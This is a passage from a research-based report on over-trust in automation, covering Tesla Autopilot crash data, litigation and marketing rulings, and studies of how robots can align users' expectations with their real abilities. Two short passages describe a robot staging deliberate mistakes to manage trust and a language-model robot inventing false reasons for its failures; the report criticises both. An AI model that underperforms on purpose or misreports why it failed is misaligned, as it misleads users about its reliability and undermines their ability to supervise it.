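In the remaining 111 crashes, drivers seem to have switched off the steering by accident. A firm enough tug on the wheel cancelled the lane-keeping but left the cruise control on, so the car held its speed while nobody steered it. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, according to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded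 by the insurance industry. A driver who didn't notice that Autopilot had stopped steering was wrong about what the car was doing at that moment, which is different from overrating its general ability.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all of its roughly two million cars with Autopilot and changed the software to improve the warnings. NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 to see whether the changes worked.

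### What drivers believe

Surveys give better evidence than crash investigations of what drivers expect their cars to do. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of regular users of Cadillac's Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, as did 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of people with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The users also said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted.

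Drivers who said they were comfortable may not have believed that the car could cope alone, since some people are comfortable texting in a car with no automation. But none of these cars was self-driving, so the answers show at least a willingness to rely on them for more than they could do. Carrier Management puts the sample at 600, which makes the gap between Nissan and the other two much too large to be due to chance. The systems didn't necessarily cause the gap, because Nissan and Cadillac may attract different drivers.

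The regulator, NHTSA, writes that the name "Autopilot" does not suggest an assistant and may lead drivers to trust the system too much, whereas rival makers prefer words like "assist" and "team". An earlier survey of more than 2,000 drivers supports this. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* reports that, of five names then on the market, "Autopilot" in particular led people to believe they could look away from the road and think about other things.

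Drivers' experience with a system may affect their comfort more than its name does. Super Cruise users were more comfortable than Autopilot users even though the name "Super Cruise" suggests less capability, so the name can't be the whole explanation. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel under certain conditions, and doing that safely for months gives them a more persuasive reason to relax than a brochure could. That would fit the pet-feeding experiment, in which experience soon outweighed the reviews.

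### What crash counts can and cannot show

Tesla's main defence has been that its cars crash less than others. According to Ullrich and colleagues, Tesla responded to the first known death, in 2016, by saying that Autopilot had covered 200 million kilometres before its first fatal crash, while human drivers have one about every 150 million kilometres.

As with a flawless run, a single crash is too little evidence to estimate a crash rate precisely. If the first crash comes after 200 million kilometres, the true average could be anything from one in about 54 million kilometres to one in several billion (at the 95% confidence level). Autopilot could therefore have been almost three times as dangerous as the average driver or many times safer. A fair comparison also needs similar roads and cars of a similar age.

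Chance matters less when there is far more driving to count, but other problems remain. According to NHTSA, Tesla learns mainly of crashes in which an airbag or a similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Tesla typically applies the same standard to its figures for driving with and without Autopilot, so the missing crashes needn't favour either, but the true crash rate is unknown. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes that were missing from Tesla's own data.

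Even a perfect crash rate would measure the car and the driver together. If attentive drivers catch most of the system's mistakes, the rate will be low even if the system errs often. A driver who takes that low rate as proof that she can stop watching removes part of what kept it low. The same applies to a household robot with a remote operator.

Critics can misuse the counts too. The counts include only people who crashed, so they can't show how common over-trust is among all Autopilot users. Drivers without any automation also look at their phones and crash, and the investigation had no such group for comparison. A crash with Autopilot on doesn't always involve trust, either. One Tesla driver in Texas crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver had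 overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

The investigation shows only that many drivers had time to react and didn't, and that the car's attention checks failed to keep them attentive before the crash. Over-trust would explain this, but so would complacency or distraction.

Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026) reported further deaths in crashes with Autopilot or the more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on. It also noted that redactions limit what the public can learn from the federal records. NHTSA is also investigating FSD. It opened one inquiry in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations, and in March 2026 it moved another, covering about 3.2 million cars, to the stage that usually precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote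 Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

### Who is responsible for the driver's mistake

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo survived.

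In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal is pending. Its supporters argue in Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punitive damages make no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to add safety features that are not standard in the industry.

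The jury's decision to split the blame fits the evidence on over-trust fairly well. A man who looks for his phone at 62 miles an hour is at fault whatever his car can do. But if a carmaker can foresee that months of smooth driving will tempt people to look away, it has some responsibility for a design that lets them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Tesla's product names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla's marketing had also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which its cars could not do. The DMV threatened to suspend Tesla's dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state, and it had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving",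 according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla is still contesting the finding. In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, described in Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, it says the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser.

Tesla has called Full Self-Driving "Assisted Driving" in Europe since October 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe*). It changed the name before regulators approved the system more widely. A before-and-after survey of European owners could show whether a plainer name changes what drivers expect, though owners who bought "Full Self-Driving" will remember the old name.

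Buyers in California have had less success. They accuse Tesla of misleading them about whether their cars had the hardware to drive themselves. In 2025 a judge let thousands of them sue together, but an appeals court reversed this in October 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the court held that the buyers could not show they had all seen the disputed claim. It did not decide whether the claim was false. Tesla denies the accusations. The case continues, and Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

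Like that court, researchers have difficulty tracing where a buyer's exaggerated idea of a machine came from. Two people can buy the same machine with the same idea of it, one from the company's website and the other from a film or a neighbour, and a year later neither may be able to name the source.

### How a supervised car differs from a household robot

A driver has only seconds to correct a mistake, so she has to watch the road all the time. The owner of the feeding robot had two days, and checking it every third day would be enough. Most housework is more like the feeding robot's task, because a badly made bed can still be fixed in the evening. But a robot carrying a hot pan past a child needs constant watching, as the car does.

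A car's assistance system does one job on similar roads, but a household robot may do a dozen jobs, and success at one is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. An owner who sees 21 flawless performances over three weeks, spread evenly across seven chores, will probably remember three perfect weeks, even though she has seen each chore only three times. Three successes are compatible with a failure rate of 63%.

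Drivers are licensed, and their cars have systems meant to check that they are paying attention. A home robot's owner needs no training and may have bought it so that she could be elsewhere, which makes her more like a passenger than a driver. Tesla's Cybercab began carrying paying passengers in Austin in September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes it as having no steering wheel or pedals. Its passengers can't supervise it, so they can only decide whether to trust it enough to get in. Someone who leaves a robot alone in her house makes much the same decision, although she could have stayed to watch it.

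## Methods for bringing expectations into line

Someone who leaves a robot alone in her house has to judge how far to trust it, and the people who build and sell it can help. They can describe it modestly before she buys it, program it to mention its limits while it works, or have it explain what went wrong after a failure. These methods aim to close the expectation gap. Schramm, Dufault and Young (2020), in *Warning*, point out that people who notice the gap are disappointed, while those who miss it trust the robot too much.

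Most experiments measure disappointment by showing people a robot that fails and asking how they feel about it. To study over-trust, researchers also need to measure whether people's beliefs have moved closer to what the robot can do. Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time and its owner believes it succeeds 90%. A warning that lowers her estimate to 82% improves her calibration, even if she likes the robot less afterwards. An apology that raises her estimate to 96% makes her calibration worse, and in the worked example at the beginning it would also lead her to stop checking.

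### Modest descriptions and warnings

The simplest method is to describe the robot modestly before people use it. Paepcke and Takayama tested this in *Judging a bot by its cover* (2010). They gave 24 people either an ambitious or a modest description of a robot pet, which was a Pleo dinosaur or an AIBO dog, and then let them interact with it. People who had heard the modest description were less disappointed and rated the robot as more competent. The opposite result was also plausible, because people who expect a clever robot might look for signs of cleverness.

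With about 12 people per description, the experiment could detect only large effects. The meaning of the higher competence ratings is also unclear. Participants may have used "competent" to mean "better than I was told", in which case the modest description lowered their standard without making their beliefs more accurate.

A warning can also concern a single task. *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010) describes an online study of 317 people, most of whom knew very little about robotics. They watched a half-minute video of a delivery robot and then read a short illustrated story in which a character asks the robot for a can of Coke. In some versions the robot warns, "OK, but it might be hard to identify Coke from other sodas." It then brings a Sprite, except in a control version where it brings the Coke.

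The mistake lowered trust in the robot. People who read that it brought the Coke rated their trust at 3.81 out of 5, compared with 2.86 for those who read about the Sprite with no warning or apology. A warning reduced this loss. Among all those who read about the mistake, trust was 3.01 with a warning and 2.73 without, and ratings of the robot's competence were 3.27 and 3.03. The warning made almost no difference to whether people thought Chris would use the service again.

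People who read the warning also thought the task was harder for the robot, so the warning corrected a belief. But they trusted the robot more than the others did after it failed at that task. This could be sensible, because a robot that can predict when it is likely to fail is more useful than one that can't.

Suppose a robot fails at 20 of 100 tasks. As before, a check counts as 1 unit of loss and an unnoticed failure as 20. If the robot gives a warning before 30 of the tasks, including 18 of the 20 it fails, its owner can check only those 30. Her total loss is then 70 units, 30 from the checks and 40 from the two failures she misses. It would be 100 if she checked everything and 400 if she checked nothing.

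If a robot says before every task that it might make a mistake, the warning is true but doesn't help a user choose which tasks to check. She can check all of them or, once she is tired of the warnings, none. The participants read about one warning followed by one mistake, so they couldn't know whether the robot's warnings would be selective enough to justify more trust.

The story method doesn't show how people would react to a robot in front of them. In *Robot Errors in Proximate HRI*, Washburn, Riek and colleagues had 35 people hang a banner with a mobile robot that made mistakes, such as dropping its end. Beforehand, they told each person that the robot had either high or low functionality. People told it had low functionality rated its reliability and their trust in it higher after working with it than before. Among those told it had high functionality, reliability ratings fell and trust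 did not change. Laurel Riek told UC Santa Cruz that the people with low expectations "recovered more quickly from the errors".

Faster recovery of trust is not necessarily better. A user who at first expected the robot to do its part correctly 60% of the time, and later expected 75%, became better calibrated if the true rate was 80% but worse calibrated if it was 50%. The results would show a positive change in trust in both cases.

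More worryingly, people with high expectations saw the robot make mistakes and thought it less reliable, yet reported trusting it as much as before. With about 17 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate fall in trust. But visitors to the Robot House also thought less of a faulty robot without becoming clearly less willing to do what it asked.

Companies could also show a robot's failures on video. Takayama told UC Santa Cruz that she wished they would release more "blooper reels" with the 199 takes before the one that worked. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such videos. The researchers showed 200 people online two or three minutes of a robot working in a restaurant, either flawlessly or with several failures. One robot was Pepper, and the other was Furhat, a talking head with a projected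 face. People then rated how well the robot could see, hear and interpret what was happening. On a scale from 1 to 7, the failures lowered the median rating from 4.0 to 2.85 for Furhat and from 3.71 to 2.71 for Pepper.

People gave their ratings right after the video, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had just watched. In the pet-feeding experiment, the effect of a clip on trust had mostly worn off after a week of use. People who saw the failures also felt more uneasy about robots in general than they had before the video, with the median rising from 3.2 to 3.6 for Furhat and from 3.0 to 3.2 for Pepper. A video showing one robot's failures might therefore make people under-trust a better robot.

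### How much a description counts once people meet the robot

What people see a robot do can weaken the effect of how it was described to them. Horstmann and Krämer, who also conducted the 2019 German survey, tested this with Nao, a small humanoid, in *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot* (2020). They analysed the answers of 162 people, nearly all of them students. Everyone first read that Nao had very advanced conversational skills. Half then read that it would one day assist people with tiring tasks, and the other half that it would surpass people and take over many of their tasks.

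Each participant then talked to Nao, which a hidden experimenter controlled. In one activity, the participant picked one of 32 celebrities or fictional characters and Nao worked out which one by asking five questions. This looks clever but needs only a list, because five questions with two possible answers each can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 characters. The conversation flowed naturally for half the participants. With the others, Nao made grammatical mistakes, misunderstood answers and sometimes could handle only "yes" or "no".

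The robot's behaviour had a much larger effect than the description of its future:

| What differed | Competence (out of 5) | Sociability (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled / clumsy conversation | 4.03 / 3.38 | 4.32 / 3.97 |
| Future assistant / future competitor | 3.78 / 3.63 | 4.23 / 4.06 |

The description of Nao's future significantly affected only how sociable the robot seemed. Nao's behaviour mattered more than the description in Horstmann and Krämer's statistical model, as it did in these averages. However, clumsiness affected perceived sociability more than perceived competence in the model, while the averages show the reverse.

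Horstmann and Krämer conclude that a robot's actual behaviour matters more than people's expectations. This holds for the expectation they varied, which was about Nao's future job. Both groups had read that Nao was highly skilled, so the experiment can't show how a modest description of its skills would have compared with an ambitious one. People who met the Nao that behaved skilfully were also rating a conversation that a person was guiding.

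The conclusion fits other evidence. In the 2019 survey, people's experience with robots and confidence with technology were linked to what they thought robots could do. After a real conversation with Nao, neither made a significant difference to the ratings, though the experiment could easily have missed small effects. A first meeting seems able to override much of the influence of people's backgrounds.

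Meeting a robot helps users calibrate their expectations only if the meeting tests the relevant ability. A conversation, for example, doesn't test whether the robot can carry a full cup.

### Ignored disclaimers and the maker's interest

A truthful description of a robot helps only if someone writes it and users take it in. In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues expect difficulties with both. Designers depend on funders and have to satisfy journalists and policymakers, who like to present new technology in a good light. Buyers don't read manuals, and even if a salesperson explains the robot's limits, its eyes, voice and movements may make a stronger impression than the explanation.

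As evidence, they cite an experiment in which people automatically took the visual perspective of a very humanlike robot even after researchers had told them it was a wax figure. In another, researchers showed children that a robot was only a mechanism, but the children still treated it as socially as other children did. Neither experiment shows that people ignore information about what a robot can do. For example, a child may know that a robot is a machine and still enjoy talking to it.

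Malle and colleagues acknowledge that the question needs testing. They propose giving some people accurate information before they meet a robot and giving others a correction afterwards. They compare the first approach to inoculation. The experiment would be especially useful if it also compared people's estimates of the robot's success rate with the rate measured in tests.

Malle and colleagues also recommend restrained design, which means leaving out features that suggest abilities the robot lacks and adding new abilities in small steps. The Roomba improved in small steps, and each change, such as replacing its coded beeps with spoken messages, required owners to revise only a small part of their mental model. Pepper, by contrast, arrived with a head, arms and an advertised "emotional engine", although according to Malle and colleagues it had no model of emotion at all.

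Small technical improvements can greatly change what users believe about a system. Malle and colleagues point out that drivers start to behave like passengers once a car does enough of the driving, even if the last improvement was minor.

Robot makers don't always gain from raising buyers' expectations. Suppose an ambitious advertisement attracts 100 buyers, of whom 30 are disappointed and return the robot, while a modest one attracts 80 buyers, of whom only 8 return it. The company keeps 70 customers with the ambitious advertisement and 72 with the modest one. But returns deter exaggeration only when buyers notice the robot's limits. An owner who over-trusts her robot and hasn't yet had an accident is a satisfied customer, so the company has little commercial reason to correct her.

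### A robot that says what it can do

A robot can describe its own abilities when the user needs to know them. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* reports a 2025 experiment in which 120 people visited an imaginary restaurant at a Swedish university. ARI, a 1.6-metre humanoid, showed them to a table and took their order on three occasions. GPT-4 generated its replies. The researchers analysed data from 113 participants after excluding the others, mostly because of technical problems.

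They compared three versions of the robot. The baseline version apologised when it detected a problem and asked again. The reactive version also explained what it had understood and what it had expected to hear. The proactive version described its abilities before anything went wrong. It said it might have trouble understanding and asked people to repeat themselves if it did. It also told them it could answer small questions but worked best if they kept to the flow of the conversation.

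| | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (out of 5) | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Would use it again (out of 5) | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| Trust in its performance (out of 7) | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.83 |
| Words per utterance, first visit | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| People who had started speaking too early, in ten sampled visits | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| People not at all familiar with social robots | 11 of 40 | 13 of 36 | 3 of 37 |

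People enjoyed the proactive robot significantly more than the baseline one and were more willing to use it again. They did not find it significantly easier to use, and they did not trust it significantly more, though the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss of trust to a gain of about 0.7 points. Making a robot more pleasant without raising trust does not harm calibration, but it does not by itself make people's beliefs more accurate.

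The researchers asked people whether they felt they understood the robot, not what they thought it could do, so the evidence about their beliefs comes from their behavior. In the sampled visits, people with the baseline robot often began speaking before it was listening, so it missed the start of what they said. In the worst-rated visits, people with the baseline robot tended to wait in confusion when it had not heard them. People with the proactive robot instead repeated what they had said, often with visible annoyance, which suggests they were less patient but had a better mental model of the robot.

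The longer sentences are harder to interpret. The researchers think people spoke more freely because they were confident the robot could follow. But the proactive robot also began with a longer speech, and people may have answered in the same style. This robot could handle such conversation, but with a weaker one, the same willingness to chat would be a sign of too much confidence.

It is also uncertain how well this would work for complete novices. Only three of the 37 people who met the proactive robot had no familiarity with social robots, compared with about a quarter to a third of the people in the other groups. People who had dealt with robots before may have found the introduction easier to use.

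The reactive robot had a different weakness. It could explain only the problems it detected, so it stayed silent if it heard nothing. It could also raise problems that didn't matter. When one customer asked it to be quick, the speech recognition added the words "find 500", and the robot asked what that meant. In the sampled visits, this version also misunderstood people more often than the baseline did (seven times against three), possibly by chance, so the comparison between them is not quite fair.

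The proactive robot repeated its introduction at every visit. The three people most familiar with robots gave it much lower ratings than others. The researchers suspect that these people didn't want information they already had. A robot in a home could give each warning once and repeat it only when the task or the user changes.

Malle and colleagues add that people seldom list their own abilities in conversation, so a robot that does so may interrupt the task or make users suspect that something is wrong. They think it would seem more natural from a robot presented as a learner, since teachers and pupils talk about what a pupil can and can't do yet. They also worry that a robot that explains itself well will seem wise or caring. If a robot fluently explains that it hears poorly, a listener may believe it but also assume that the robot understands everything it does hear.

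### Showing an attempt through movement

Users also draw conclusions from how a robot moves. According to UC Santa Cruz, when Takayama first encountered PR2, a robot made by Willow Garage, it rolled up to her at the entrance, paused, spun its head around and drove away. She felt insulted, although the robot was only planning a new route.

Takayama, Dooley and Ju borrowed two techniques from animated film to make robots' behavior easier to understand. The robot showed forethought before it acted and reacted visibly to success or failure afterwards. A robot at a door might look at the handle before trying it and hang its head if the door stayed shut. In an online experiment with 273 people, both techniques improved people's impressions of the robot.

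A robot's reaction to failure can be informative, because it suggests that the robot has detected the failure. But hanging its head after failing to open a door doesn't make the robot any better at opening doors, so if the gesture raises users' opinion of the robot, it may make their expectations less realistic.

An animator had helped to design such movements by hand. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, saw the work and asked whether a robot could come up with them itself. In 2018, Kwon, Huang and Dragan presented a method for tasks beyond a robot's physical limits. If a robot just stops when a pot is too heavy to lift, a person watching can't tell whether it has crashed, changed its plan or failed to recognise the pot. The method searches the movements the robot can still make for the one most similar to a successful lift. The hand stays on the pot, which won't move, while the rest of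 the arm moves as if it were lifting.

A viewer can then see both what the robot is attempting and why it can't do it. In the researchers' user study, the movements conveyed both, and people were also more willing to work with the robot in future. The better understanding matters more for calibrating expectations, because someone who sees that the pot is too heavy has learned a real limit and can give the robot a lighter one. Greater willingness to work with the robot may or may not be justified.

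Pagliarani and colleagues describe how to measure the first part, which they call legibility. It depends on the probability that a viewer assigns to the robot's real goal $g$ after seeing its movement $\xi$ up to time $t$:

$$\ell(t) = p(g \mid \xi_{0:t}).$$

Suppose a robot is about to reach for one of two cups, and a viewer at first thinks either is equally likely. If the robot's first movement is four times as likely when it is reaching for the left cup as when it is reaching for the right, the viewer should now be 80% sure that it is reaching for the left one (4 ÷ (4 + 1)). The earlier the viewer becomes sure, the more legible the movement is.

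The robot can make its goal clearer by swinging its arm far out to the left. However, someone who already knows which cup it is reaching for would expect a direct reach, so the exaggerated swing makes the movement less predictable. In a narrow kitchen, the swinging arm could also startle or hit the user.

A robot's movements convey its goals better than most of its abilities, as Malle and colleagues point out. An arm can show that a pot is heavy, but no obvious gesture shows that a robot can't tell salt from sugar or has forgotten where the keys are. People still wanted an explanation even when the Baxter robot described earlier used gestures. Movement also helps only if the user is watching, and users who trust a robot too much may be in another room.

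A robot could also adjust its behaviour to the user's trust. *Trust-aware control in proximate human-robot teaming* (Washburn, Matsumoto and Riek, 2021) describes a system that estimated a user's trust every three seconds from the robot's performance, whether the user had taken over, and the user's answers when asked if their trust was rising or falling. When trust dropped, the robot changed its behaviour to regain it. A system that responds only to lost trust can correct under-trust, but it can also reduce justified doubt.

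The same researchers mention the opposite idea, that a robot could deliberately perform less reliably when a person trusts it too much. Dropping a plastic cup might remind the owner to watch when the robot carries a glass. But staged mistakes also mislead the owner about the robot's reliability. If it accidentally drops one plastic cup in a hundred and drops another four on purpose, she will think it is five times as clumsy with plastic cups as it is. If the robot can detect that she is overconfident about the glass, it would do better to tell her.

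### Explaining a failure

After a failure, a robot can apologise, make amends or explain. Lee and colleagues tested apologies and amends in the Coke story. People rated the robot's competence at 3.27 when it apologised for the Sprite and 2.99 when it only said "OK", although apologising did not make it better at telling cans apart. Giving Chris the drink for free made up for the mistake without suggesting that the robot would make fewer mistakes in future. People thought Chris would be more satisfied with the free drink (2.68 against 2.16), but their own trust in the robot hardly differed (2.85 against 2.84).

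An explanation could improve calibration more, because it can identify the ability that failed. Yadollahi and colleagues tested this in a second online study with 415 people. Participants first watched one of the restaurant videos, which gave them high or low expectations of Pepper or Furhat. They then saw the same robot make three mistakes in a museum. The robot either explained each mistake in one sentence or said nothing about it.

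| Mistake | Furhat's explanation | Pepper's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Looked the wrong way while speaking | The visitor was too far away | Its camera had a problem |
| Talked over someone | The visitor's voice was too low | The visitor's voice was too low |
| Furhat's speech became unintelligible; Pepper dropped an object | Its motor functions had a problem | The object was too heavy |

For Furhat, people who heard the explanations rated the robot's ability to see, hear and interpret higher than people who didn't, whether they had started with low expectations (p = 0.04) or high ones (p = 0.03). People with low expectations were also more satisfied with the explanations than people with high expectations (3.56 against 3.25 out of 5) and found Furhat more expressive. Yadollahi and colleagues suggest that a good explanation pleasantly surprised people who expected little. For Pepper, neither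 the explanations nor the earlier expectations made a significant difference.

The researchers offer several reasons for the contrast. Dropping an object is more disruptive than a lapse in conversation, and an apology doesn't undo it. Furhat's face has movable eyebrows and suits a spoken explanation, while Pepper's face is rigid and its body movements may distract from its words. The study can't separate the effects of these factors, because the robots differed in their bodies, tasks and mistakes.

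The wording of the explanations may also have mattered. Furhat blamed two of its mistakes on the visitor, which implies that it sees and hears well enough when people stand closer and speak up. Pepper said it had a problem with its camera, so viewers who believed it had no reason to rate its sight more highly. The remark about the heavy object concerned what Pepper could carry, but Yadollahi and colleagues had left out the ratings for moving and handling objects because Furhat can't move around. The study therefore could not detect whether people learned something true about Pepper's strength. The explanations that left Pepper's ratings unchanged may have been at least as good for calibration as the ones that raised Furhat's.

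Even the benefit for Furhat is uncertain. A test comparing all four Furhat groups found no significant difference in how well people thought it could see and hear (p = 0.23). Expressiveness ratings differed significantly in the test (p = 0.0003), but the published medians for the two groups are identical, so one is probably a misprint.

The mistakes seem to have changed people's beliefs more than the explanations did. People who had seen Furhat work flawlessly in the restaurant and then heard it explain its mistakes in the museum rated its ability to see and hear at a median of 2.85. In the first study, people who had seen only the flawless video rated it at a median of 4.0. The two groups were different people, but the lower rating fits Horstmann and Krämer's finding that a robot's recent behaviour strongly affects how people judge it.

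An explanation also has to be true. Yadollahi and colleagues wrote theirs in advance, but a robot with a language model can generate a plausible but false reason for any failure. For example, if the robot tells a user that her voice is too low when its microphone is broken, she will speak up to no effect and still believe that it can hear. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting the robot to reasons that its sensors or error logs support, and having it say when the cause is unknown.

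A robot's appearance may affect how people react to its mistakes, even before it explains them. Vattheuer, Baecker and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Trust*, found that people trusted a public kiosk more when it had a humanoid form, and lost less trust in it after functional errors. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* describes a study with a seemingly opposite result, in which conversational mistakes by an expressive humanoid made people more suspicious than identical mistakes by an emotionless one.

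The kind of mistake may explain the difference. People may forgive a humanoid's technical fault but consider an awkward remark rude when it comes from a robot with an expressive face. Neither reaction does much to help people calibrate their expectations. Forgiving technical faults means ignoring some of the best evidence of what a robot can't do, and a robot that seems rude may still be good at physical tasks such as carrying plates.

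### The methods compared

Expressive movement is among the methods with the best evidence of improving people's understanding of a robot. The augmented-reality markers described earlier are also worth comparing, because that experiment measured how often people were right about what Pepper could see.

| Method | Evidence | Outcome measured | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest description | Paepcke and Takayama: 24 people with robot pets. Washburn and colleagues: 35 people hanging a banner | Disappointment, competence, reliability, trust | Small samples; higher trust may be too high |
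| Warning before a hard task | Lee and colleagues: 317 people reading a story | Perceived difficulty, trust, competence, satisfaction | Useless if the robot gives it before every task |
| Video of failures | Yadollahi and colleagues: 200 people online | Perceived ability to see, hear and interpret | May wear off; can cause unease about other robots |
| Restrained design | Malle and colleagues: argument and examples | None | Makers may profit from high expectations |
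| Statement of abilities | *What Can You Say to a Robot?*: 113 people with ARI | Enjoyment, trust, ease of use, way of speaking | Tiresome when repeated; few complete novices heard it |
| Expressive movement | Takayama and colleagues: 273 people online. Kwon, Huang and Dragan: user study | Impressions of the robot; understanding of its goal and obstacle | Can't easily show limits of recognition or memory |
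| Apology or free drink | Lee and colleagues: same story | Competence, trust, satisfaction | An apology can make a weak robot seem more able |
| Explanation of a failure | Yadollahi and colleagues: 415 people online | Perceived ability to see, hear and interpret; satisfaction with the explanation | May be false; unclear why it helped only one robot |
| Augmented-reality markers | Wang and colleagues: 41 people with Pepper | Correct guesses about what it could see | Needs a headset; some people misread the markers |
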